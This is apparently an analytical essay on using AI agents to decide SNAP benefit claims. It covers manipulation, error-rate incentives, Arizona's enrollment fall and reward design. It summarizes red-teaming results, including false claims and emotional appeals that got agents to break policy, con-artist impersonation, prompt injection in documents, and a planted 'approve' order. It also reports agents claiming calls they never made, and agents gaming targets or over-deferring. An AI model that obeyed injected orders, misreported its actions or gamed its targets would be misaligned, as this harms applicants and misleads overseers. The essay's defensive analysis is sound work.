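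The test used hardship stories at three levels of emotional intensity, in both eloquent and fragmentary prose, and ran each prompt 20 times on eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama models. The stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4), and the most intense had no more effect than the mildest. Only Mistral-7B showed a detectable change, approving slightly less often after a sad story, but its rate of unusable answers also differed between conditions, which could explain the result.

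When Chun and Elkins removed the instruction telling the models to ignore the stories, the shift was still just 1 point. In a separate test, they deleted the rules that made personal stories inadmissible and placed the story among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They call this negligible, but an effect near the top of that range would matter in a program with millions of applicants.

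Hardship stories may sway the model more when a rule is vague. In one extra case, the model had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress," and hardship stories raised approvals by 8.2 points, though the interval includes zero, so this may be chance. SNAP's income limits are precise, like the credit score rule, but deciding whether the brother "usually" eats with the family takes judgment, as in the student's case.

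The experiment also gave each model the whole case in a single message. A real applicant can read the agent's reply and try again.

### Users who talked agents out of the rules

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, let users keep trying. One model acted as an airline's customer service agent, and another played a customer who wanted something the airline's policy forbade, such as canceling a nonrefundable ticket. The researchers used 20 such requests and ran each one four times. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

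| What the customer did | Runs in which the agent broke policy |
|---|---|
| Simply asked | 42.5% |
| Kept insisting | 47.5% |
| Appealed to emotion | 50% |
| Planned around the policy | 70% |

Emotional appeals succeeded in 40 of 80 runs, only six more than just asking, so this experiment conflicts less with Chun and Elkins than it first seems. False claims were more effective. Customers who planned had studied the policy and might claim, for instance, to have bought insurance that would have allowed a refund. When the researchers removed the part of the system that planned such claims, the success rate fell to about 47 percent, the same as for customers who merely insisted.

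Nakash and colleagues assumed that the customer had read the entire policy. That is generous for an airline but realistic for SNAP.

Newer models follow policy better when the customer isn't trying to trick them. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of 24 forbidden requests in all four trials on a later version of the same airline test. But determined liars still get through. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that can spend their owners' money. Another model played a con artist who impersonated someone the owner trusted and worked up from small requests to large ones.

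All 11 models sent money or gave away sensitive information in some of the conversations. On the Chinese-language tasks, the rate ranged from 17 percent for GPT-6 to 84 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These rates don't apply to a benefits agent, because applicants would tell it different lies. But no model checked even a third of the claims it had reason to check, and a benefits agent that checked so few would be easy to defraud.

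How easily an agent can be manipulated also varies with the setting. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 manipulative messages on five models across ten kinds of customer service and found airline support the easiest to exploit. An agency therefore can't rely on a vendor's test results from another industry.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An applicant who can't persuade the agent may try to hijack it by planting instructions in material it reads. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 models, using material such as emails and web pages. Every model followed planted instructions at least some of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro,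 and more capable models were not reliably safer.

The contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for this kind of attack, not as an estimate for ordinary use. Even so, a low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each of 500 false claims had an independent 0.5 percent chance of hijacking the agent, the attacker would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

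Most of the contest's scenarios also required the hijacked agent to hide what had happened from its user. A caseworker who reads only the agent's summary of a file could miss such an attack.

Chun and Elkins found the same weakness in the models that had ignored sad stories. A direct order to approve, placed at the start of the prompt, raised the approval rate from 34 to 85 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, while DeepSeek V3 and the larger Llama model approved every case. This was a harsher test than a hidden line in a pay stub, because an applicant's document wouldn't normally appear at the start of the prompt.

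A defense against con artists may fail when they also inject orders to the agent. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to GPT-5.4, con artists' success rate fell from 18 percent of conversations to 0.6 percent. When the con artist also used prompt injection, the rate was 45 percent despite those instructions. With Claude Opus 4.6, adding prompt injection lowered the rate from 35 percent to 16 percent, perhaps because the injected orders made the con artist easier to detect.

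### Building the defenses

The agency should first separate the documents the agent reads from the instructions it follows. One component can read the aide's pay stub and enter the employer, pay period, hours and gross pay in a fixed form. A second component sees only that form and proposes the decision. The first component can't approve payments, and the form has no field for a hidden sentence telling it to do so. The sentence might still make it enter a false amount, so the agency also has to check the amount.

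Telling a model that the policy outranks the applicant is a much weaker safeguard, and Nakash and colleagues had little success with it. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked better, but customers who planned around the policy still succeeded on more than 80 percent of requests when they had four tries.

The agency should identify the facts that decide a case and confirm them with a source the applicant doesn't control. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some people in Brazil have tried to get temporary disability benefits with medical certificates written by AI. The government has responded with AI tools that look for fakes. Those tools have to improve as the forgeries do, but asking the clinic whether it issued the certificate works however convincing the forgery is.

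In the hardest tasks that He and colleagues designed, accomplices controlled the channels the assistant would use to check the con artist's story, and they confirmed it. The agent should therefore call the clinic that employs the aide on a number from the state's own records, not the one printed on her pay stub.

Ordinary code should then verify that the call took place. Across 160 of the Chinese-language conversations, He and colleagues counted 195 occasions on which Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have done something it had not. Safety instructions raised the count for another model, GLM-5, from 187 to 221. A note in the aide's file that the agent "spoke to the employer" should count only if the phone log shows a call.

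The agency should also limit what an applicant can do through chat alone. The aide can make statements and send documents there, but payment should require a confirmed identity, plus proof of the decisive facts unless the law lets the state collect that proof later. If someone asks in a chat to change the bank account, the agency should confirm the request using contact details it already has.

Adding an AI supervisor doesn't necessarily limit what people can talk an agent into. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop that the company let an AI agent run. Employees talked the agent into selling at a loss, and one convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a proposal. Losses exceeded $1,000, according to OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). Anthropic added an AI manager to keep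 the agent disciplined, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as the 100-plus it refused. Making the agent look up prices and delivery times before it answered helped more.

Kang and colleagues got better results from a supervisor with a narrower job. Before the airline agent changes any record, a second model checks the conversation against the policy and marks each requirement as met or unmet. It then either allows the change or sends the agent the unmet requirements. With GPT 5.4, the share of tasks handled correctly in all four trials rose from 46 to 58 percent, and the agent refused every forbidden request. In both the airline and the shop, the supervisor ran on the same model as the agent, so the checklist may explain the better results. Another possible explanation is that the airline's customers were mostly honest, while Anthropic's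 employees were trying to cause trouble.

Limits should also cover repeated attempts. In the airline test, customers who planned around the policy succeeded in 70 percent of single runs, but when each request was run four times, they succeeded at least once on 85 percent of requests. If the benefits agent starts afresh each time, a dishonest applicant can keep changing one answer until the application passes. The agent should see an applicant's earlier answers and ask why one has changed, without assuming fraud, since honest people also correct mistakes.

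Finally, the agency should compare cases, because 30 files with the same hidden sentence or bank account may all come from one thief. Ordinary software can match the files and give the agent the shared details without the earlier decisions. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, 2026) shows why including those decisions is risky. In one example, a model approved a borderline request to refund a video game in one of six tries without past cases, in all six with three past cases marked as approved, and in none with the same cases marked as denied. If the agent sees earlier decisions, a thief who gets one fake claim approved could therefore make the next copy more likely to succeed. The agency still needs random checks to find tricks that match no known pattern.

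### When applicants use their own agents

Honest applicants may also send near-identical letters, because many of them use the same AI tools. Schmitz and colleagues studied "agentic flooding," their term for AI agents straining a government service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They searched 12 countries and found 84 likely cases, nine of them in benefits and social protection. They counted a case only if officials or a credible outside source had attributed the surge to AI.

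In 87 percent of the cases, people used language models to write text and did the rest themselves. The researchers found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites and filing on their own. Some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

These cases can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 include figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. Autonomous filing may be more common than it looks, because officials notice a suspiciously polished 40-page letter, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

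Longer letters can create a backlog even if the number of applicants stays the same. In the earlier queue example, reviewers could just keep up with 200 one-hour cases a week. If AI-written attachments add 15 minutes to each review, they can finish only 160 a week, and 320 families are waiting after eight weeks.

Governments can respond by making it harder to apply, for example by charging fees or requiring in-person appointments. Both measures are quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues expect that they would stop most surges, though neither would make individual letters shorter. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, and even a small fee would fall hardest on the people the program is for. In-person appointments are a real obstacle for a thief with 500 stolen names, who would need a different person to attend each one, but also for the aide, who might have to give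 up one of her remaining shifts to attend.

Adding capacity avoids those harms but takes longer. A state can hire reviewers, use its own AI to sort incoming mail, or redesign the application. Hiring also costs states more now that they must pay 75 percent of SNAP's administrative costs, up from half, according to Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*.

If applicants submit too much text, the sensible first step is a form with short fields for specific facts. It takes less time to review, leaves less room for hidden instructions, and doesn't require the aide to travel. The state should keep one open box for circumstances the other fields don't cover. If the problem is duplicate or stolen identities, digital identity checks make more sense, with in-person checks for applicants whose identity is still in doubt.

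Propel had leading AI agents apply for SNAP. They found the right website and started the application, and at their best they uploaded documents and pointed out discrepancies. They also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. If the aide's own agent misstates her income and she doesn't notice, she has made an honest mistake, and the state's agent shouldn't treat it as evidence that she meant to deceive.

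Companies that help people apply for benefits should also coordinate with the states. In 2015 the tax software TurboTax began faxing SNAP applications for its users without arranging it with the states. Some arrived as nothing but symbols, and the company soon shut the service down. Propel wants AI-assisted applications to be labeled, and wants users to review every fact that affects eligibility and see the full text of anything they agree to. With labels, a state could measure whether AI-assisted applications fail more often. But if caseworkers came to treat the label as a warning sign, applicants would have a reason to hide the help they had used.

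An applicant's agent could also act like the persistent, well-informed customer in the airline experiment. If the aide tells her agent only to get her approved, it might slant an answer in her favor without asking her. That risk is a good reason for the state to confirm the decisive answers with her directly, which it can already do in the SNAP interview.

### What resistance costs

An agent that ignores every appeal to sympathy will ignore some that matter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes case on appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model followed precedent. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it to decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that even when the model's answers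 mentioned the sympathetic facts, they treated them as legally irrelevant.

That might be useful when an agent applies an income limit, but benefits law sometimes makes hardship relevant. For example, an agent trained to discount such stories would be bad at applying California's hardship waiver for overpayments. Chun and Elkins warn that resistance to emotion may be undesirable where compassion is appropriate, such as in disability accommodations.

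In the same experiment, when a changed fact altered the right answer, the models gave the new answer 82 percent of the time. They almost always did so in the loan and triage cases, but only 44 and 55 percent of the time in two grade appeals that depended on documentation. Benefits cases often depend on documentation too, so a model that barely responds to a sad story may also fail to respond when an applicant supplies missing proof.

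Safeguards that can't read the conversation also block honest people. Kang and colleagues compared their checker with fixed code that looked at the details of each action but not the conversation. With that code in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 5 of 26 legitimate requests in all four trials, down from 13. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of their checker, it blocked every legitimate change because it had no evidence that the customer had agreed.

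People who write unusually face a similar risk. The aide's letter might look suspicious because she translated it with an app, copied a template from a legal aid group or had a chatbot write it. If hidden instructions are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag innocent files, just as a good fraud detector can. When a file is flagged, the agent should take the facts from a clean copy or pass the file to a person, but it shouldn't hold up the application because of the flag alone.

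An agent can resist the emotion in a letter and still use the facts. Suppose the aide's letter says she is ashamed to ask for help, her landlord has just raised the rent, and she has $40 left. Her shame has no bearing on the decision, but the new rent and the $40 may put her on the seven-day track. The agent should therefore screen her again that day and add the rent to the facts to confirm.

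## How to write the trade-off into rules, targets and training

The agent will screen the aide again only if its instructions tell it to, and it may still skip the step if its training or its managers reward something else. SNAP now gives states a strong financial reason to watch their payment error rate. That rate leaves out the families a state wrongly turns away, so using it as an agent's main target would be a serious flaw.

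### Two error rates, only one of which costs money

The payment error rate is the share of SNAP benefit money that a state over- or underpaid. Auditors draw a random sample of households receiving benefits and work out what each should have got. A $100 overpayment and a $100 underpayment count as $200 of errors rather than cancelling out. Auditors ignore an error of $58 or less unless the household didn't qualify for SNAP, in which case its whole benefit counts as an error.

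The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) report in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points and underpayments for 1.33, and that most overpayments went to families who qualified for SNAP but received the wrong amount.

Corinth sets out how the rate will determine each state's share of the benefit bill from October 2027:

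| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, a state can choose its rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. Based on the 2025 rates, Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that states would owe roughly $9 billion in the first year.

The law also delays the charge for states with error rates above 13.33 percent, which rewards some of them for staying inaccurate. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year and may now owe about $100 million. If it had not improved, it would have owed nothing in the first year.

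A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers denials, terminations and suspensions. It counts inaccurate decisions, as well as correct ones if the state acted late, followed the wrong procedure or sent an unclear notice. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports a rate of 44.5 percent in fiscal 2023, up from 23 percent in 2016. But the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17 percent of cases. A newer table from the agency puts the 2024 rate at 43.81 percent, ranging from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia.

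FRAC (2026) overstates the problem when it takes a rate above 50 percent to mean that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. The rate includes correct refusals with faulty paperwork and leaves out the eligible people a state did pay. FRAC also points out that the measure can miss applicants who can't get through to a caseworker for their interview, because the state can record a proper denial for failing to complete it. Neither rate therefore shows how many eligible families a state turns away.

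The two measures also have very different consequences. A state with an above-average case and procedural error rate has to write a plan to improve, but it doesn't pay a share of benefits. In 2018, Congress ended the bonuses that rewarded low rates. FRAC gives the extreme example of a state that denies every application and gets a payment error rate of zero. Such a state would have no rate, since it would have paid no benefits to divide by, but a state that paid only a few very simple cases could come close to zero.

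### Which families make the rate worse

A state can sometimes lower its payment error rate by enrolling people rather than refusing them. Corinth shows that enrolling a household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate.

Suppose a state has paid *B* dollars in benefits, *E* of them in error, and is considering a household with a benefit of *b* and an expected error of *e*. Approving the household would change the state's expected error rate from *E*/*B* to (*E* + *e*)/(*B* + *b*), which is lower only if *e*/*b* is lower than *E*/*B*. In a state with an error rate of 10.6 percent, approving a $300 benefit would lower the expected rate if the household's expected error is below $31.80 and raise it if the expected error is above that.

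The expected error is an average over what the auditors might find. If they were certain to find a $45 overpayment to an eligible family, the error would count as zero because it is under $58. But if a family has a 15 percent chance of being ineligible and its benefit is otherwise right, its expected error is 15 percent of $300, or $45.

A retired man who lives alone on Social Security might have a 5 percent chance of being ineligible, because his income rarely changes and no one else lives with him. The aide's chance might be 15 percent, because her shifts vary and her brother may or may not belong to the household. She is probably eligible, but enrolling her would worsen the state's expected rate. The same is true of many self-employed people, people with several part-time jobs, and families who can't easily prove who lives with them.

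An agent that paid only the families who improved the rate would refuse anyone with more than a 10.6 percent chance of being ineligible. Under the earlier pricing formula, that cutoff treats one wrong payment as about eight times as bad as one false denial, a ratio no legislature voted for.

A state trying to get below 6 percent has reason to be stricter still. At that rate, a $300 benefit allows only $18 of error. Enrolling a family with an expected error of $20 would lower a rate of 10.6 percent, but it would slightly increase the error the state must remove to reach its target.

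Corinth points out that the formula also gives states a reason to enroll very poor families who clearly qualify for large benefits. Better checking can make the aide worth enrolling too. If the agent gets her employer to confirm her hours, and this cuts her chance of being ineligible from 15 to 5 percent, paying her lowers the state's rate. A state without enough staff to check may find it cheaper to turn her away.

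An agent trained only to lower the error rate might also learn to overpay people. Corinth shows that because auditors ignore errors of up to $58 for eligible families, a small overpayment adds to the benefits in the denominator without adding to the errors. If 1,000 families receive an average benefit of $300 and the errors total $31,800, the rate is 10.6 percent. Giving an extra $50 to 800 eligible families who had been paid correctly would lower the rate to about 9.4 percent, even though those 800 payments would now be wrong. It is illegal for a state to do this on purpose. Corinth proposes dividing the errors by the benefits that families were due instead of the benefits they received.

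### How Arizona lost half its recipients

In April 2026, 473,793 fewer people in Arizona received SNAP than in July 2025, when the law passed, a fall of 52 percent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Children accounted for 205,223 of that decline.

Arizona Capitol Times' *How many of those cut from SNAP are still eligible?* (2026) reports that State Senator John Kavanagh attributed the fall to "massive fraud in the system." His evidence was that Arizona's caseload had fallen much further than other states' under the same federal law. Michael Wisehart, who runs the state agency responsible for SNAP, replied that Arizona had tightened its screening sooner and that the payment errors it was trying to prevent were "not fraud cases." A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it implausible that the state suddenly uncovered fraud by half of recipients,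 and notes that the agency doesn't claim this. Kavanagh's comparison does show that the federal law can't explain the whole fall.

The law's new work requirements account for some of the losses, but CBPP had estimated that they put only 147,000 Arizonans at risk. Arizona Agenda reports that they could not have cut people off before November 2025, and enrollment started falling earlier. According to CBPP's *Arizona’s SNAP Participation Is Plummeting*, households of every type lost benefits, including those the new restrictions didn't cover. In *Food stamp enrollment plunges* (Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler, 2026), Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation suggested that some of the national decline was a natural fall from pandemic levels. That doesn't explain why Arizona was so different from other states, and its unemployment rate was rising at the time.

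Arizona also asked for more proof when it had fewer staff to review it. In September 2025 the agency stopped taking applicants' word for their household size, utility costs and medical spending. One woman who lived alone had to find someone to confirm in writing that she did, and to give their name, address and phone number. Eligibility staff had already dropped from 1,370 to 880 in the year to July 2025. If the extra proof made each case take 25 percent longer, the remaining staff could have handled only about half as many cases as before. By December, 18,000 applications were more than 30 days old.

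Amber Anders, a mother of five who had moved from Oregon, told Arizona Agenda that she waited four months and had a two-hour interview before the state denied her for not filing the right documents. She had sent a friend's letter confirming who lived with her. One supervisor had told her this would be enough, but another employee decided it wasn't.

Wisehart said the agency relied less on self-reported information partly to lower its payment error rate, and that this led to more denials. The governor's press secretary told ProPublica that federal policy had forced the agency to take "difficult but necessary steps" to reduce the rate. Wisehart thought some of the people who lost benefits were probably still eligible but could not say how many. More than 84,000 people re-enrolled between April and October 2026, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona SNAP Recipients Say They Were Cut Off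 Despite Meeting Eligibility* (2026). Many were probably eligible all along, though others may have qualified again after their circumstances changed.

It isn't yet clear whether the stricter screening reduced errors. Arizona's payment error rate rose from 8.84 percent in fiscal 2024 to 10.80 percent in fiscal 2025, but the agency started demanding more proof only in September, the last month of fiscal 2025. APHSA (2026) warns that the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the new law. Arizona's latest case and procedural error rate, 28.85 percent, is for 2024, before the screening changed.

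Corinth looked for the same pattern in other states. The law's first-year rules gave some states a stronger incentive than others to cut errors in fiscal 2026. If that incentive was driving people off SNAP, caseloads should have fallen further in the states where it was stronger.

| Payment error rate in 2024 | Reason to cut errors in 2026 | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weaker, since they would owe nothing in the first year | −7.0% |
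| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | −10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | None, since a high rate would delay the charge | −7.2% |

Without Arizona, the middle group's average is −9.0 percent. Corinth found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and the middle group's extra decline disappeared when larger states counted for more.

The result is evidence against the simple explanation that the states with the most to lose cut the most people. It can't rule out a response that all states shared, and the states with the highest error rates will also face the charge eventually. Arizona officials say the error rate influenced their decisions, which is better evidence about that state than a comparison of averages. But because of the staff shortage, we can't tell how much of the fall the target caused.

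An agent could have removed Arizona's staffing bottleneck and still made things worse. If managers had given it the September instructions and a 6 percent target, it could have sent every request for proof the same day and denied everyone who didn't reply. That would have prevented the backlog of 18,000 old applications, but eligible families would have lost their benefits sooner.

### Putting the eligibility rules in code

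To avoid this, an agency can start by separating the law from the agent's judgment. "Rules as code" means turning a law's conditions into a program that always gives the same answer for the same facts. In a hybrid system, a language model reads the evidence and ordinary code applies the rules. Promise's energy-aid agent already leaves the arithmetic to code, and a benefits agency could do the same with eligibility rules.

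For the aide, the language model would fill in a record like this one, with a link to the passage that supports each entry:

| Fact | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | $1,400 | Her statement | Pay stubs requested |
| Monthly pay | $2,800 | State wage record | Old and unconfirmed |
| Cash and savings | $40 | Her letter | Not yet checked |
| Monthly rent | $1,500 | Her letter | Not yet checked |
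| Brother shares meals | On weekends | Her statement | Policy question |

The record keeps both pay figures. If the model had to choose one, the code would treat a disputed number as settled, and a reviewer might never learn that another figure existed.

The code also needs to allow "yes," "no" and "unknown" as answers to each condition. Treating missing income as zero will make people look poorer than they are, and treating missing proof as a failed condition will deny people because they reply late to mail. When an applicant has to meet every condition, a single confirmed "no" makes her ineligible. If none of the answers is "no" but at least one is "unknown," her eligibility is still unknown.

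When a fact is missing, the code can often still reach an answer by trying every plausible value. Suppose the aide, her children and her brother count as a household of four with no other income. The usual limit on gross income for four people is 130 percent of the federal poverty line, which Arizona Agenda puts at about $42,900 a year, or $3,575 a month. The aide is under the limit whether she earns $1,400 or $2,800 a month. The agent still needs to know her pay to calculate the benefit, but the conflict between the two figures is no reason to suspect that her income is too high.

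The seven-day track gives a different result. If she earns $1,400 and has $40, her income and savings total less than her rent, so she qualifies for urgent help. If she earns $2,800, she doesn't qualify on that ground. The code should report that the answer depends on her pay, and a written rule should specify which figure to use while the agent checks it.

Some legal terms can't be usefully turned into code. A program can check whether the aide's brother eats with the family on more than half the days in a month, but the legal test is whether he "usually" does. A programmer who picks a number has made policy without the authority to. The code should return "unknown" for such cases until a policy specialist decides how to treat them.

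Code applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one, as Australia's debt scheme showed. Policy staff should therefore write test cases with agreed answers before programmers start work. The tests should include people with irregular pay, since a program that averages income will pass any test in which each person's pay is the same every week.

The agency also needs to date every version of a rule. In January 2026 Arizona announced that it would stop offering same-day interviews to people with extremely low incomes, then reversed itself within days. In February it said it would lower an income limit for some applicants from 185 to 130 percent of the poverty line, then rescinded the change in March. If the agent records which version of the rules it used for each case, staff can find every denial made under a withdrawn rule and reopen it. If a manager edits the agent's instructions without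 recording the change, staff may have no way to find those cases.

### Separate limits for separate harms

Code can apply the rules, but officials have to decide how much error they will tolerate where the agent uses judgment. A single score would let a gain on one measure hide a loss on another. If the agent prevented $50,000 of fraud and wrongly refused 20 more families, managers might see a better score and never learn about the families. An agency should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. The figures below are only examples.

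| Harm | What to count | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | Eligible people refused, suspended or cut off | 1% of eligible people |
| Fraud losses | Money obtained by deliberate deception | 0.5% of benefits |
| Delay | Time from filing to payment or a correct denial | 2% of cases past the legal deadline |

The third limit sets the point at which managers have to add staff or stop optional checks. It doesn't make it legal to decide 2 percent of cases late.

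How the agency defines these measures matters as much as the numbers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, and the agent denies 240 people, 40 of them wrongly. About 17 percent of its denials are wrong, and it has refused 5 percent of eligible applicants. Now suppose another 160 people apply whose incomes are far above the limit, and the agent correctly denies them all. Only 10 percent of its denials are now wrong, but it has still refused the same 40 eligible applicants. The agency should therefore count false denials as a share of eligible applicants. Since nobody knows exactly who is eligible, it has to estimate how many are by checking a sample of cases.

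The agency should measure delay in a way that the agent can't reset by denying an application. If the agent denies the aide on day 29 for a missing document and she applies again the next day, a careless report would show one on-time decision and one new application. The agency should count both applications as one case, dating from the first, unless her circumstances have changed. Its delay figures should also include people who gave up after failing to reach anyone. In Arizona, Robin Gittleman Gonet, who is disabled and homebound, told The Phoenix Focal that she called daily to complete an interview within a five-day window and reached only an automated system.

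To measure fraud, the agency should add confirmed losses to an estimate, based on random checks, of the losses it missed. It should not assume that every dollar the agent flags is a dollar saved. An agent judged by flagged dollars could improve its results by accusing more people, as Michigan's unemployment system did with the state agency's encouragement.

An agency that sets limits still has to weigh what they cost against the harm they prevent. If lowering the limit on false denials from 2 to 1 percent spares eight families a false denial and costs $8,000 in extra reviews, the agency is paying $1,000 to prevent each one. Officials can decide whether that is worthwhile, and people who disagree can see what they decided.

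The limits on fraud and delay may also conflict. If a wave of suspicious applications arrives when half the reviewers are on leave, the agency may not be able to meet both. The agent should alert a named official rather than decide for itself which limit to break. It should also show the official the likely effects of the available options, such as paying for overtime, postponing low-value reviews or making provisional payments where the law allows them.

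The state will still have to report its federal payment error rate. Managers can try to lower it by fixing confusing forms and checking benefit calculations, but they should leave it out of the agent's instructions. An agent that knows the state could lose $200 million has a reason to doubt the aide that is unrelated to her evidence.

### Deciding in advance what a missing fact means

Written defaults tell the agent what to do when it can't establish a fact in time. Without them, the model has to make up a policy for each case, and it may treat two identical families differently. For the aide, SNAP's own rules already settle what to do about an unconfirmed wage record or an employer who won't answer. The agency could add defaults such as these:

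- When checking whether she needs urgent help, use the pay she reports.
- If she tried to schedule an interview and the agency did not offer one, record the delay as the agency's.
- If the agency already holds a document, do not ask her for it again.

The interview default would help with the gap in the case and procedural error rate. The agent can check the phone log before preparing a denial for a missed interview. If the log shows that the aide called six times and never reached anyone, she didn't miss the interview in any ordinary sense.

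A good default should also include the conditions for departing from it. For example, the agent could accept the aide's word that she lives with her children, but ask for proof if another household has claimed the same children. Arizona's rule required everyone to prove their household size, even when nothing contradicted their statements. SNAP rules allow this, but an agency should first estimate how many errors the extra proof would prevent and how many eligible people would fail to supply it.

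Officials should publish the defaults that affect applicants' rights. The aide needs to know, for example, that an unanswered call to her employer doesn't end her application. Publishing them also lets legal aid groups spot bad defaults before the agent applies them to thousands of families.

### Why past decisions make poor lessons

A state could train the agent on thousands of old cases, but many of the decisions in them are wrong. Nationally, 17 percent of decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits in fiscal 2023 were inaccurate. An agent that reproduced all of those decisions would look perfect when tested against the files, but about one in six of its adverse decisions would be wrong.

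Imitating past decisions can even make the old mistakes more common. Suppose that in the past, 60 percent of self-employed applicants who missed a letter were denied, and half of those denied were eligible. An agent trained to predict the most likely outcome would deny all such applicants, because most were denied before. If the other 40 percent were eligible and had been paid, false denials would rise from 30 to 70 percent of these applicants.

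Procedural denials cause a related problem. A woman who missed her interview and a man whose income was too high are both recorded as "denied." An agent trained on files that don't distinguish the two may learn that people who miss interviews are ineligible. This risk would be especially high with decisions from Arizona's backlog.

The agency should instead have experienced staff re-decide a sample of old cases without seeing the original outcome. They should label each case as eligible, ineligible or undecided, and list the facts that support the label. If staff disagree because a rule is vague, the agency should clarify it before training the agent. The sample should include many people with irregular earnings, shared homes and limited English, because an overall average could hide mistakes in their cases.

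Staff can also make training cases by changing one fact at a time. In one version of the aide's file, they could remove the date from her pay stub, so that the right response is to ask when she earned the money. In another, they could change her employer's name, which shouldn't affect the result. In a third, they could raise her pay above the limit. These cases are a more direct way to teach the agent to respond to the facts that matter than old decisions are.

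### Giving the agent credit for asking

Training often rewards a model for desirable answers. If the agent earns one point for every closed case, it will learn that tracking down a missing pay stub isn't worth the time, because a denial or a payment closes the case at once, while a phone call to the employer may leave it open for another week. A daily target for closed cases creates the same pressure after training.

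Suppose instead that the agent gets 1 point for a correct decision, loses *k* points for a wrong one and gets *r* points for deferring, which means reporting that it lacks the facts to decide. If its chance of being right is *q*, deciding earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average. It should decide only when *q* is above (*k* + *r*)/(1 + *k*).

| Points lost for a mistake | Points for deferring | Decide when the chance of being right is above |
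|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 98% |

The first row describes an ordinary accuracy score. It penalizes a wrong answer no more than admitting that a fact is missing, so the agent always gains by guessing. In the last row, deferring scores almost as high as a correct decision, so the agent will send reviewers nearly everything. The Colorado unemployment experiment showed how easily a model can go from too little caution to too much.

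The agency can reduce this problem by giving credit only for useful deferrals. The eligibility code can test each one by trying different values for the missing fact. If the aide's pay could change her benefit, the agent earns credit for asking about it. If her brother's income couldn't affect the result, the agent earns no credit for asking and receives a small penalty for wasting her time. The agent should also lose points if it requests a document the state already has. These rules discourage the agent from asking for everything just to be safe.

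Mistakes shouldn't all have the same penalty either. The agency can set a larger *k* for a false denial than for a small overpayment, and a large one for paying someone who uses a stolen identity, based on the weights it has already given each kind of error. Some actions should be blocked rather than penalized. If the law requires a person to make a fraud finding, for example, the software should prevent the agent from making one, because an agent that only loses points for it may still do it when the expected reward is high enough.

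An agent can also learn to earn credit without doing the work. If it gets points for contacting employers, it might write "called employer" in the file without calling. The agency should award those points only for calls that appear in the phone log.

The timing of the reward matters too. If the agent is rewarded as soon as it closes the aide's case, a wrongful denial counts as a success for weeks, until she appeals or applies again. The agency could hold back part of the reward for 90 days, the time she has to request a hearing, and reduce it if she turns out to have been eligible. But many wrongly denied people never come back, so an agent rewarded for avoiding appeals might favor denying people who are unlikely to file one. Part of the final score therefore has to come from denials that staff pick at random and check themselves.

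Before using the agent, the agency should test it on the same files with instructions that put different kinds of pressure on it. One version could mention only the eligibility rules, another could add that the office is behind on its daily target, and a third could warn that the state will lose money if its error rate stays above 6 percent. If the agent is more likely to deny the aide in the second or third version, even though her evidence is the same, it has learned to put the targets ahead of her eligibility, and the agency should retrain it before it handles real applications.

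## How to audit approvals, denials and delays

Staff have to check denials at random because a wrong denial leaves much less evidence than a wrong payment. If the agent overpays the aide, the mistake may surface when a newer wage record arrives or when she renews. If it wrongly denies her, she may borrow from relatives and never contact the agency again, and her file will then look the same as that of someone who was correctly denied.

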